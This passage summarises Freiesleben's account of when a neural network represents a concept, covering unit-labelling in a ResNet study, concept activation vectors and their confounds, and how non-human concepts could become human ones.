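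He holds that a network represents a concept only if some part of the network becomes active when the concept applies, and removing or changing that part changes how the concept affects the network's predictions. Units that researchers have labelled with human concepts often fail to meet this standard. In one study he discusses, researchers matched up to 37 units of a ResNet to "airplane", but they counted a match even when a unit's active area and the object overlapped by only 4% of their combined area.

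Foreign concepts are even harder to find. One method, testing with concept activation vectors, uses pictures with and without a concept to find a direction in feature space that separates the two sets. Researchers then move along that direction to see whether the network's output changes. They have used this method to show that a network relies on red to recognise fire engines. But the method can confuse one concept with another, such as orange with basketballs if basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures. It also requires people to supply examples, which they can't do for a concept they don't have.

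The boundary between human and non-human concepts could move, however, because people acquire new concepts. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person can use it and communicate effectively about it. If researchers found a way to display a faint pattern so that people could learn to recognise it, the pattern would become a human concept, but it would still be non-robust if a small change to the picture could reverse it.
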